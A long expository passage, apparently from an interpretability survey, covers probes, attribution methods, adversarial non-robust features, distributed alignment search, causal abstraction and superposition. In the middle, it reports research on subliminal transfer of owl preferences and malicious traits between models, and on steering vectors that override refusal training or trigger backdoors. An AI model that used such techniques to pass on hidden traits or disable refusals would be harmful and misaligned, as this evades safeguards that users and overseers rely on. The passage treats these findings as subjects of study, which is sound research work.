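Work from 2025 and 2026 has found more cases where a network seems not to use information that probes can decode, though closer inspection suggests that some of this information is used. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small networks to close nested brackets, as in ([{}]). Probes could read how deeply the brackets were nested, but deleting the depth directions had no effect on accuracy in the harder versions of the task. Instead, each closing bracket depended on a link to the bracket it had to match. Blocking that link cut accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link cut it by 1.4. But further interventions showed that the decodable directions help to select the link, so the authors think the network probably does use them.

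Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, also found the reverse case, in which an activation affects a network's answer although probes do poorly on it. This case matters more for knowledge that nobody has described. They studied a network that counts simple shapes in an image by dividing the image into patches and keeping a separate activation for each. In the last layers, a linear probe could read the total count from a single shape's patch more than 90 per cent of the time, yet patching in a different activation there had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, probes did poorly on the same patches, but when the researchers took a shape's activation from an image with two shapes and patched it into an image with only that shape, the network's answer changed from 1 to 2.

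The shape was the same in both images, so its activation must have carried information about the rest of the image that the probe for the total count could barely detect. A similar patch from an image with three shapes raised the answer from 1 to 2 but never to 3, which suggests that the patch held a partial or different quantity. Huang and Chang's preliminary explanation is that later layers collect weak traces of the count from many patches.

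The counting experiment rules out only one description of the middle-layer patches, that they encode the exact total in a linear form. A causally influential state with no description would at first give the same kind of result, but so would a describable one, such as the Othello board, if someone had only tried "black" and "white" with a linear probe.

### The best direction for reading may be poor for control

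Suppose one unit holds a signal plus some noise, s + n, and a second unit holds only the noise, n. The network's output depends only on the first unit. The best linear probe for s subtracts the second unit from the first and recovers s exactly, so half of the probe's weight is on a unit with no effect on the output. Steering along (1, −1) still works, but a step of length 1 raises the output by only 0.71, compared with 1 for the same step along (1, 0).

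*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) argues that a direction can predict a concept well by exploiting correlated variation without being the most effective direction for changing that concept. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to directions with a large effect on later computation. The restricted probes detected concepts about as well as unrestricted ones and steered better, with a median improvement in steering that ranged from 17 per cent in Llama to 118 per cent in Gemma.

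The difference between what a probe can decode and what a network uses can be large. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) examined how Llama-3.1-8B handles conflicting instructions. The direction that best separated the cases raised the study's compliance measure only from 0.132 to 0.156, while an average of probes for the separate constraints raised it to 0.530. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found that probe directions for category relations often controlled predictions weakly in Qwen3 14B but did better in two Llama models. A decodable property can also be a very small part of an activation. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) reports that a probe can classify sounds from the top layers of one speech model, although phonetic information accounts for a negligible share of the variation in those layers.

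Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, analysed a single probe for truth using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds activations from a large learned dictionary of directions, or features. They instructed Gemma-2-9B to answer true-or-false questions wrongly. Only 22 of the 200 features most aligned with the probe were also among the 200 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Removing features on both lists flipped up to 27 per cent of answers. Removing the same number from only the probe's list flipped 6 per cent, and removing random features flipped 1 per cent.

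Some of this difference arises because the researchers chose the shared features partly for their estimated effect on the answer. The difference also shrank, to 12 versus 8.5 per cent, on statements they had not used to rank the features. Even so, a probe can accurately tell true statements from false ones while getting much of its signal from features that hardly affect whether the model says "true".

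### What an attribution score measures

Feature attribution doesn't need a list of concepts. One standard method, integrated gradients, comes from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* by Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017). It compares an input x with a baseline x′, such as an all-black image, and moves in a straight line from one to the other. Along the way it adds up how sensitive the output f is to each input feature:

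IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ [∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

Take f = x1 × x2, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). At the point α along the line, both inputs equal α. The derivative of f with respect to x1 is x2, which is α there, so the score for x1 is

(1 − 0) ∫₀¹ α dα = ½

By symmetry, x2 also gets ½, so the two scores add up to 1, the total change in f. This property is called completeness.

The function g = (x1 + x2)/2 has derivatives of ½ everywhere, so it produces the same scores. Yet f depends on both inputs together, while in g each input contributes independently. If x2 is 0, raising x1 from 0 to 1 leaves f unchanged but adds ½ to g. The scores show how much of the output to credit to each input, but not how the function combines them. They also depend on the baseline. If the baseline for f is (1, 0) instead of (0, 0), x1 gets 0 and x2 gets 1.

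Researchers can also compute such scores for internal directions, where the difference between influence and meaning matters more. A direction might receive 40 per cent of the credit for a diagnosis without anyone knowing what it represents. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) distinguish *causal faithfulness*, where a score correctly predicts the effect of changing a variable, from *semantic faithfulness*, where the variable's label correctly describes what it encodes. In their example, a variable labelled "sports" also carries information about gender, which makes the label incomplete even if the score is correct.

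The authors work for Guide Labs, which builds models with labelled concepts, and they stand to gain if methods that explain a model after training fail. But their objections to attribution don't depend on the company's alternative. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, but users often want to know what would happen without the feature. And replacing a word with zeros may produce an input unlike anything in training, so the network's response may reveal little about the word's usual role.

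### Scores that barely depend on the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested whether attribution maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly matter, depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the weights of a trained image classifier with random values, one layer at a time from the output backwards, and recomputed the maps. Guided backpropagation maps hardly changed after the upper layers were randomized, although the network needs those layers to tell one class from another. The maps still outlined the objects because the method behaves much like an edge detector. Plain gradients passed the test, but the test is weak because it only requires the map to change when the network does.

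Bilodeau and colleagues proved a more general limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024). Their theorems cover methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients. A method is linear if its scores for a sum of two models are the sums of its scores for each model. For sufficiently flexible kinds of model, complete and linear methods can do no better than random guessing at questions such as whether a small increase in a feature would raise the output.

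An example with one input shows why. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, f(x) = x and g(x) = 3x − 2x² both go from 0 to 1, so completeness gives the input a score of 1 in each case. But at x = 1 the slope of f is 1 and the slope of g is 3 − 4 = −1, so a small increase in the input raises f and lowers g even though the scores are the same. The theorems don't rule out finding the effect of a small increase in some other way, such as making the increase and running the model.

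*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites these results along with reports that probes, sparse autoencoders and some causal methods also produce plausible explanations of random networks. It argues that the deeper problem is that several incompatible explanations often fit the evidence equally well. It therefore recommends that researchers state which alternatives they have ruled out and report all the explanations that remain, instead of picking one.

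Random networks are a good test for false discoveries, but they can't show whether a method misses something a network has learned, because a random network has learned nothing. To test for such misses, researchers need a case where they already know that some illegible pattern has an effect.

### Pictures with the wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues created such a case in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For example, they took a photograph of a dog, changed its pixels slightly until a trained classifier identified it as a cat, and then labelled it "cat". To a person it still looked like a dog. They did this to the whole training set, trained a new classifier only on the altered photographs and their new labels, and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

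The new classifier was 63.3 per cent accurate when the researchers had picked each false label at random. Guessing would give 10 per cent, and normal training gave 95.3 per cent. In a harder version, they replaced each class's label with the next one on the list, so a classifier that learned from the visible content would learn the wrong answer every time. Accuracy was still 43.7 per cent. On a simplified version of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, accuracy was 87.9 per cent with random labels and 64.4 per cent with shifted ones.

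Ilyas and colleagues explained the result by distinguishing two kinds of useful feature. Suppose there are two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and a feature f assigns a number to each image. The feature is *useful* if E[y f(x)] > 0, meaning that it agrees with the label on average. It is *robustly useful* if it still agrees on average after an adversary makes the worst possible small change δ to each image, so that E[min over δ of y f(x + δ)] > 0. A useful feature that is not robustly useful is *non-robust*. The tiny changes to the dog must have added non-robust features of cats. These features must also occur in real photographs of cats, or the new classifier would have learned nothing that helped it classify those photographs.

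Several researchers replied in the journal *Distill* later that year. Gabriel Goh showed that some robust features had leaked into the version with random labels, since a simple classifier restricted to robust features reached 23.5 per cent accuracy on it. The same check on the harder version gave about 7 per cent, below chance, so the 43.7 per cent result is the safer evidence. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial changes that fooled one classifier but from which a new one learned nothing useful, so at least some adversarial examples are just errors of a particular network.

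Eric Wallace argued that the new classifier was learning from the old one, through its mistakes. To show this, Wallace used a classifier of handwritten digits to label pictures of clothing, so the labels made no sense. A new network trained on those pictures and labels then recognised about 91 per cent of real digits. This changes the explanation of how the information was passed on, but the old classifier in the CIFAR-10 experiment had learned from natural photographs, so its mistakes could still pass on regularities that hold in the world.

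The philosopher Cameron Buckner asks in *Understanding Adversarial Examples Requires a Theory of Artefacts for Deep Learning* (2020) whether these features are real properties of cats that people fail to notice or artefacts of the way networks process images. An artefact can still be informative. A lens flare comes from the camera, but it reliably shows that there was a bright light nearby. Buckner thinks scientists need a theory of such artefacts before they can decide which ones to trust. If non-robust features are like lens flares, describing one may require describing part of the network as well as the photograph.

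These features influence the output and predict the right answer, but people looking at the picture don't see them, so they are unnamed, at least for now. The experiments don't show that the features are incompressible, because they didn't test whether the features have a short description. An attribution map would help little, since it could show which pixels mattered but not what pattern they formed.

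### A preference for owls in lists of numbers

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues found something similar in language models. They told a model, the "teacher", that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They kept only the responses that contained nothing but numbers, then trained a fresh copy of the original model, the "student", on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the original model answered "owl" about 12 per cent of the time, and the student did so more than 60 per cent.

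Harmful traits also passed from teacher to student. One teacher had become broadly malicious after training on insecure code. The researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its lists. A student trained on the filtered lists still gave harmful answers to nearly 10 per cent of a set of open-ended questions, compared with less than 1 per cent for students of a normal teacher.

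The trait passed only between models that had started from the same or very similar initial weights. Other models mostly couldn't pick it up, though they should have been able to if the numbers had contained a hidden message about owls. Showing a model the lists in its prompt instead of training it on them didn't transfer the trait either, and models asked to detect the trait in the numbers failed.

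A short calculation shows why the starting weights matter. Suppose that teacher and student both begin at weights θ, and that the teacher has since moved a small distance to θ + εd. On any input, their outputs then differ by about εJd, where J is the table of how strongly each output depends on each weight. If the student takes one small training step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by

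ηε JᵀJd

The dot product of this movement and the teacher's change, d, is ηε|Jd|², which is never negative. Imitating the teacher on *any* input therefore moves the student in the direction of the teacher's change or, at worst, perpendicular to it, even if the input has nothing to do with owls. A student with different initial weights has a different J, so the argument no longer applies.

Cloud and colleagues illustrated this with a small network for recognising digits. They gave it three extra outputs with no assigned meaning, then trained a student network to match a teacher network on only those outputs, using images of noise. The student then recognised more than half of real handwritten digits, but only if it had started with the same initial weights as the teacher.

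The calculation doesn't settle how the effect works in language models, because the owl student was trained only on the numbers its teacher produced, not on the teacher's full outputs. In *It's Owl in the Numbers* (2025), Zur and colleagues proposed that a model's output layer ties some words and numbers together, so that making "owl" more likely also makes a number such as 087 more likely. They found that telling a model it loves 087 increased its preference for owls. In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2025), Schrodi and colleagues disputed that such ties are necessary. They traced the transfer to a few places in the lists where teachers with different preferences would have produced different numbers. Leaving those places out of training mostly stopped the transfer, and rewording the prompts usually did too.

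The effect of the number lists depends on the weights of the model that trains on them, so studying the numbers alone would not reveal it. The experimenters can easily describe what the student acquired because they chose owls themselves. An auditor who knew nothing about the owls would have to think of them before using a probe to test for them.

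## Can interventions identify a representation without a description of it?

Anyone can change an activation without knowing what it means, so intervening looks easier than probing, but it is hard to work out what the effect shows. The best-developed methods compare the effect with the prediction of an algorithm that the researcher wrote down beforehand. Others search for any change that has a large effect and interpret it afterwards.

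### The same swap in a network and an algorithm

Stanford AI Lab explains the basic operation with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose a researcher thinks the network adds the first two numbers to get a subtotal and then adds the third. An *interchange intervention* tests this by making the same swap in the researcher's algorithm and in the network:

1. Run the algorithm on a *base* input, say 1, 3 and 5. The subtotal is 4 and the answer is 9.
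2. Run it on a *source* input, say 4, 5 and 6. The subtotal is 9 and the answer is 15.
3. Run it on the base input again, but replace the subtotal with the 9 from the source run. The answer is now 9 + 5 = 14.
4. Pick the part of the network that might hold the subtotal, patch its activation from the source run into the base run, and see whether the network also outputs 14.

An output of 14 rules out several other ideas about what the part holds. If it held only the first number, the output would be 4 + 3 + 5 = 12, and if it held all three, the output would be 15. But the output would also be 14 if the part stored the first two numbers separately instead of their sum, so the swap tests what the part contributes to the output, not how the part stores it.

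*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of base and source pairs for which the algorithm and the network agree after the swap. A network can answer every ordinary question correctly and still score badly, because it reaches its answers in some other way. If the two agree under all matching interventions, the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the condition as

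τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm and i is an intervention on the network. The function ω translates that intervention into one on the algorithm, and τ translates the network's state into values of the algorithm's variables. Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and running the algorithm under it. As *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes, this agreement doesn't show where the network represents each variable. To show that, the researcher must also assign each variable its own block of the network.

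*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) fits ablation, patching, steering and many other methods into this scheme. The algorithm can be as simple as an input, an unspecified intermediate state and an output. Patching a whole layer always satisfies that algorithm, since everything the network does afterwards depends on the layer. So an interchange intervention doesn't strictly need a meaningful description, but it reveals very little without one.

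### Learning where to make the swap

A distributed variable has no neuron of its own to patch. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced in their paper on the rotated network, learns the directions to patch instead. Let b be the base activation and s the source activation. R is a table whose rows are perpendicular directions of length 1. DAS replaces b with

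b + RᵀR(s − b)

Multiplying by R measures how far the two activations differ along the chosen directions, and multiplying by Rᵀ turns that measurement into a change in the activation. The components perpendicular to those directions don't change.

In the toy network with two hidden units, the correct R has the single row (1, 1)/√2. The base input (0, 1) has activation (1, −1), and the source input (1, 0) has activation (1, 1). The difference s − b between these activations is (0, 2). R maps it to √2, which Rᵀ maps to the change (1, 1). Adding this change to the base activation gives (2, 0), and the output is 1. The network produces the same activation for the input (1, 1), so the swap has changed x1 and kept x2.

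DAS learns this direction by training. Suppose it starts 20 degrees from the first unit's axis, at about (0.94, 0.34). The swap above then gives an output of 0.44, and a swap from (1, 1) into (0, 0) gives 1.20. Both should be 1. Training gradually rotates the direction to reduce these errors, which disappear at 45 degrees.

The target value of 1 comes from the algorithm "return x1". Without an algorithm, DAS has no errors to reduce. The symbolic description is therefore an input to the method, and the output is a set of directions. DAS can show that a described variable has a distributed representation, but it can't find a variable that nobody proposed.

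The researcher's description has to specify which values a variable takes and what follows from them, but not how the network computes them. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested an algorithm for multiple-choice questions that first finds the position of the right answer and then retrieves the letter beside it. The algorithm gets the position from a lookup table, which leaves open how the model works it out.

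### How well the search works

Mueller and colleagues compared DAS with patching the whole activation and with patching selected raw neurons, principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) or sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. The neurons, components and SAE features did not depend on the choice of algorithm, but the researchers used the algorithm to decide which of them to patch. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) republished the scores alongside those of newer methods in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. The table gives the percentage of swaps that had the predicted result, averaged over layers, with the best layer's score in brackets.

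| Variable | Model | DAS | Raw neurons | Principal components | SAE features | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent of a city | Llama-3.1 8B | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 62 (74) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| Position of the right choice | Llama-3.1 8B | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 53 (74) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| Carried 1 in addition | Llama-3.1 8B | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 37 (56) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |
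| Carried 1 in addition | Gemma-2 2B | 31 (35) | 33 (43) | 32 (44) | 32 (44) | 29 (35) |

DAS usually did best, and SAE features did no better than raw neurons. DAS has an advantage because it optimizes its directions for the test itself, while the other methods choose from a set fixed beforehand. That advantage can't explain why SAE features did no better than neurons, since both are fixed beforehand.

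The low scores for the carried 1 are harder to interpret. Llama can add, since it answers 96 per cent of the benchmark's additions correctly, but it may not add by carrying, or it may represent the carry in a way that DAS can't isolate. The search can also fail. In Gemma's best layers, selected neurons score 43 against 35 for DAS, even though any set of neurons is a set of directions that DAS could have found if it had enough rows. A low score is therefore evidence against a particular algorithm combined with a particular search, and only weak evidence that the network's knowledge has no description.

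### Swaps that work through an unused pathway

High scores can mislead as well. Take a network with one input x, which is 0 or 1, and three hidden units:

h1 = x

h2 = 0

h3 = x

output = 2h2 + h3

The network computes its output entirely through h3. The output ignores h1, and h2 is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but never does because it is always 0. Swapping along the direction halfway between the first two units, (1, 1, 0)/√2, with x = 0 as the base and x = 1 as the source, adds (½, ½, 0) to the base activation, because the two activations differ by (1, 0, 1). The output becomes 2 × ½ + 0 = 1. The reverse swap changes the output from 1 to 0. Interchange intervention accuracy is therefore perfect, although neither swap changes h3.

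Makelov, Lange, Geiger and Nanda described this problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023). It arises when one direction in the network's activations carries information about the input but doesn't affect the output, while another affects the output but carries no such information. Swapping activations along a direction between them makes the output depend on that information, even though the network never connects the two directions itself.

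Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that a swap isn't wrong merely because part of its direction has no effect on the output. Suppose two units both hold x, but only the first affects the output. Both units change when x changes, so the natural direction for x is (1, 1), and swapping along it reproduces the source activation exactly. In the three-unit network, by contrast, the swap sets h2 to ½ or −½, values that no input produces. On this view, components that don't affect the output are harmless, and a swap is suspect when it creates an activation that the network would never reach by itself.

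That warning sign is not always so clear. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao et al., 2026) reports a similar effect from directions that a network may use in ordinary runs. English verbs agree with their subjects in number but not in gender, so both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" continue with "is". The researchers nevertheless trained an alignment on a small language model, Pythia-1b, so that patching in the activation of a feminine subject made "are" more likely. It also worked on sentences not used in training. The alignment linked a direction that distinguished masculine from feminine subjects to one that influenced the number of the verb. The researchers call the result a *parasite feature*. The alignment was only slightly more flexible than a rotation, since it could also stretch and skew two of the rotated coordinates.

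Nobody would seriously propose that a language model makes verbs agree with gender, but Mueller and colleagues had proposed the carried 1 as a real variable, which makes that case more worrying. Rotations had failed to isolate it in Llama, but the slightly more flexible alignment succeeded. The researchers then examined the two-dimensional plane that the alignment had found. Activations for sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, but moving an activation along the other diagonal changed the answer by 10. For genuine number agreement, by contrast, singular and plural sentences already lay in the parts of the plane that produced singular and plural verbs, respectively.

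Removing the whole plane from Llama's activations lowered accuracy on addition from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while removing random planes left it at about 99.1. The plane could control the answer, but the model barely needed it. The researchers caution that the small drop is strong evidence of this rather than proof, because networks sometimes compensate for a missing part.

The three-unit network shows why it matters that they removed the whole plane. With x = 1 the activation is (1, 0, 1). Removing only the misleading direction leaves (½, −½, 1), which changes the output from 1 to 0 and makes the direction look essential. The output changes because the removal pushes the dormant unit from 0 to −½. Removing both of the first two units leaves the output at 1.

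### With a flexible enough map, every algorithm fits

A rotation is one kind of *alignment map*, an invertible function that rewrites an activation in new coordinates before the swap and converts it back afterwards. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens if researchers may use any invertible function.

The toy network with two hidden units suggests an answer. An algorithm could first compute D, which is 1 if x1 and x2 differ and 0 if they match, and then output 1 if D and x2 differ and 0 if they match. The result is always x1, so the algorithm agrees with the network, but computing D is unnecessary and nothing in the network does it.

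An unrestricted map can make this algorithm fit perfectly by relabelling each of the network's four activations with the pair (D, x2). Suppose we swap D from the input (0, 1) into a run on (0, 0). The label changes from (0, 0) to (1, 0), which is the label of the activation for the input x1 = 1, x2 = 0. The network then outputs 1, as the algorithm predicts. The other swaps also match the algorithm's predictions.

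No rotation could make the swaps produce the algorithm's answers. With (0, 0) as the base, the answer must be 1 if the source is (0, 1) or (1, 0), but 0 if the source is (1, 1). Swaps along fixed directions in this network have effects that add up, so if (0, 1) and (1, 0) each raise the output by 1, (1, 1) must raise it by 2.

Sutter and colleagues prove that an unrestricted map can align any algorithm for a task with any network, under five assumptions:

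1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
3. Every layer has activations that lead to each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The proof constructs the map one layer at a time. Because different inputs produce different activations, a sufficiently complicated function can recover the input from an activation and compute the value of any variable in the algorithm. The map puts that value in one coordinate and the rest of the information about the input in the others. A swap can then create a combination of coordinates that matches no ordinary activation. Because this combination never occurs in normal use, the inverse map can be defined to send it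 to any activation. Some activation leads to the output that the algorithm prescribes, so the proof uses that one, and the map in effect contains a table of the right answers.

Such a map might exist without anyone being able to learn it, so Sutter and colleagues also trained some. They used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm's one internal variable recorded the order of the two names. With a sufficiently complex nonlinear map, interchange intervention accuracy was near perfect even for models with random weights. The 410-million-parameter model only began to learn the task around training step 3,000, yet the nonlinear map fitted it at every step they tested. Linear maps came close to a perfect fit only once the model had finished training.

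A random model doesn't solve the task, so the theorem doesn't cover this result. The map must have supplied most of the ability to pick the right name. Interventions therefore have the same problem that control tasks revealed in probes, where a flexible probe can itself learn the answer.

It also makes some apparent progress hard to judge. In the follow-up to MIB, methods that added a nonlinear function during training raised the average score for locating a city's country in Llama from 58 to 70. Arad and colleagues warn that such methods may locate variables that the model doesn't have, and call for more controls.

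Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem. They compare it to an older argument by Hilary Putnam and John Searle that simple definitions of computation make it too easy for a physical system to count as running a program. They are willing to say that a network *implements* every algorithm the theorem allows, since the map does give control over the network, but they deny that every such algorithm *explains* it. A good explanation should also predict what the network will do in new cases, and a map that works through a table of answers won't do that.

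Some evidence supports this distinction. When Sutter and colleagues tested their map on names that were not in its training data, accuracy was low. Geiger, Harding and Icard also cite work in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how a model would handle variants of a task, such as comparing prices in Turkish lira instead of dollars.

But testing on new inputs is only a partial safeguard. The gender alignment in *Parasite Features* also passed when tested on new sentences of the same form, so the new cases have to differ more substantially. Choosing them and predicting the right answers again requires the algorithm. Restricting the search to linear maps is also a limitation, because a network may store information nonlinearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard mention small recurrent networks that store a sequence by using a vector's direction to represent each symbol and its size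 to represent the symbol's position. A linear search could miss this scheme, even though it can be described in one sentence.

### Looking for a large effect first

Mack and Turner dropped the algorithm altogether in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* (2024). They add a vector θ to the activations in an early layer and train it to change a later layer as much as possible. In simplified form, the method looks for the θ that maximises

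‖z(θ) − z(0)‖, with ‖θ‖ = r

Here z(θ) is the later activation with the vector added, z(0) is the same activation without it, and r is a fixed length. The limit on length prevents the method from succeeding simply by adding a huge vector. Each new vector must be perpendicular to those already found, so that the search doesn't return the same one again.

Interventions can identify a representation without a description of it, at least in a network as simple as the toy network with two hidden units. Adding a vector of length 1 at an angle φ changes the output by (cos φ + sin φ)/2, which is largest at 45 degrees. A search for the direction with the largest effect therefore finds (1, 1), which represents x1, without using a description of x1.

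The result for the three-unit network is less encouraging. The search finds the direction (0, 2, 1)/√5, which raises the output by about 2.24. This direction lies mostly along the dormant unit because the output is more sensitive to that unit than to h3, the unit that the network uses. A step of the same length along h3 raises the output by only 1. Maximising an effect can therefore favour pathways that the network never uses.

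By training on a single prompt, Mack and Turner found vectors that had recognisable effects on language models. Some overrode a model's training to refuse harmful requests, and others triggered backdoors, which are hidden behaviours deliberately trained into a model. Their later method, deep causal transcoding, learns many such vectors together by fitting a simpler network to how changes in an early layer affect a later one.

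This reverses the order of work in DAS. The vector comes first, and a person then names it by reading what the model writes. This helps an auditor who doesn't know what to look for. But the name describes the change in the model's behaviour, and we may still have no description of the vector itself. If the vector makes a model comply with harmful requests, the later layers can produce compliance when pushed in that direction. We don't know whether an ordinary prompt ever pushes them that way, or whether the direction represents harmfulness, obedience or some mixture that happens to disrupt refusal.

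Joshi and colleagues describe sparse shift autoencoders, which give up control in exchange for a stronger guarantee about what they recover. The autoencoders learn from pairs of inputs that differ in a few unknown concepts. Under stated assumptions, they recover the concepts that changed, except for their order and scale, as variables without names or units. A researcher doesn't have to name the concepts, but the concepts must vary independently across the pairs. If sentiment and topic always change together, for example, the method can't separate them.

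### Prompts that no text could produce

Continuous prompts show even more clearly that a representation can control a model without having a clear meaning. A continuous prompt replaces the embeddings of real words with vectors trained for a task while the model's weights stay fixed. Researchers sometimes try to interpret these vectors by finding the words with the nearest embeddings.

Khashabi and colleagues tested this kind of interpretation in *Prompt Waywardness* (2021). They chose an arbitrary text and trained a continuous prompt to do two things at once: perform a task well, and stay close to the embeddings of that text. Roughly, they minimised

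task error + γ × distance from the chosen text

where γ sets how much the distance matters. The resulting prompts performed within about 2 percentage points of the best continuous prompts of the same length. This was true even when the nearest words described a different task, or one that contradicted the task the prompt performed. Larger models allowed closer matches to the chosen text with a smaller loss of accuracy.

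A vector near a word's embedding doesn't necessarily have that word's effect. Many vectors near each embedding never occur in ordinary use, and small changes to a vector there can greatly change the model's behaviour. The experiment shows that nearest words are an unreliable description of a prompt, but it doesn't show that the effect can't be described, since the researchers knew which task they had trained the prompt to perform.

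It is also weak evidence about what knowledge the model contains. Twenty vectors with 1,000 entries each contain 20,000 trained numbers, so the prompt may supply part of the solution instead of just activating an ability the model already had. No text produces these vectors, so the model's response to them may not resemble its response to any text.

### From control to use

Controlling a network's output by changing activations along a direction shows that later layers respond to the change. To show that the network uses the direction, a researcher also needs evidence that ordinary inputs move activations along it and that the network's normal performance depends on those movements, both of which can be checked without naming the direction.

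In the three-unit network, for instance, a researcher could restrict the search to differences between activations that real inputs produce, which all lie along (1, 0, 1). Swapping along this direction reproduces the source activation, so the dormant unit stays at 0 and h3 changes as it should. Including the idle unit h1 in the direction is harmless, as in the case that supports Wu and colleagues.

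This restriction helps less in a large model, where ordinary activations vary in many directions. Gender and number both vary naturally, so the restriction wouldn't reliably exclude the parasite feature that links them. The researcher would also have to test whether the model needs the whole plane, as the experiment on addition did. With enough checks of this kind, interventions could provide good evidence that a network relies on a state that nobody has described.

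Calling the state knowledge also requires that it could be wrong. Geiger, Harding and Icard consider a network that compares pairs of objects and treats one mismatched pair as a match. If the internal state represents sameness, the network has misrepresented that pair. But a slightly longer algorithm with the exception built in fits the network perfectly, and under that description the network made no mistake. They conclude that we can speak of misrepresentation only if we sometimes prefer a simpler description to a more accurate one. Interventions can measure how well each description fits, but those measurements don't settle which one to prefer. A researcher with no description of the state can't make that choice, because there are no descriptions to compare.

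## Does spreading a concept over many neurons put it beyond description?

An experimenter can intervene along any direction without describing it first, but a large model has far too many directions to try them all. Individual neurons are an obvious place to start, but they don't always match the properties a network represents. For example, the toy network with two hidden units represented x1 along a direction between its neurons. That network had two properties and two neurons, so rotating the axes gave each property its own coordinate. No rotation can do this for a network that represents more properties than it has neurons, as many researchers came to think language models do.

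### Three features in two dimensions

According to the *superposition* hypothesis, networks fit in the extra features by giving them overlapping directions. The smallest example has three features and two neurons. Each feature is either present or absent, and the three directions have length 1 and lie 120 degrees apart:

d1 = (1, 0)

d2 = (−0.5, 0.87)

d3 = (−0.5, −0.87)

The activation is the sum of the directions of the features present. To read a feature, a later layer takes the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction and replaces any negative result with 0.

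| Features present | Activation | Reading of 1 | Reading of 2 | Reading of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A feature that occurs alone is recovered perfectly, but two that occur together weaken each other, and three cancel out. The scheme therefore works only if features rarely occur together. If each of the three is present on 5 per cent of inputs, independently of the others, two or more occur together on about 0.7 per cent of inputs. This rises to 50 per cent if each is present on half of inputs. In the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic researchers compare this to compressed sensing, which recovers a signal from surprisingly few measurements because most of the signal is zero.

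Neither neuron in the example stands for a single feature. The first goes up for feature 1 and down by half as much for features 2 and 3. Researchers call a neuron that responds to several unrelated things *polysemantic*. But polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition. *Superposition Is Not Just Neuron Polysemanticity* lists three other causes of polysemanticity, including perpendicular features that don't line up with the neurons, as in the toy network with two hidden units.

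Three names and three directions completely describe what the activation represents, so superposition makes features hard to find without making them indescribable.

It also makes the connections between features harder to interpret. Suppose one component adds d1 to the activation and a later component reads along d2. The dot product of d1 and d2 is −0.5, so the weights link the two components even if the link serves no purpose. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) calls such useless or harmful links interference weights. Anthropic had earlier found that many links in Claude 3.5 Haiku join features that were never active together across millions of tokens (words or pieces of words). Someone who had named every feature correctly could therefore still attribute a function to weights that have none.

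### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover the features' directions from the activations alone. Its encoder turns an activation x into a list of strengths, one for each entry in a dictionary of directions:

f = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_pre) + b_enc)

W_enc is a table of weights, b_pre and b_enc are lists of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. The dictionary usually has many more entries than the activation has dimensions. A decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of the dictionary's directions, x̂ = W_dec f + b_pre. In the basic design, training minimises

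‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

with every dictionary direction held at length 1. The first term measures how badly the SAE rebuilds the activation. The second is a penalty on the total strength of the entries, which encourages the SAE to use few of them. The constant λ sets the balance between the two.

In the three-feature example, a dictionary containing d1, d2 and d3 can rebuild any single feature with one entry at strength 1. A dictionary of four directions, two along each neuron's axis, can rebuild the same activations, but feature 2 then needs two entries, at strengths 0.5 and 0.87, which total 1.37. The penalty is therefore lower for the dictionary with the true directions.

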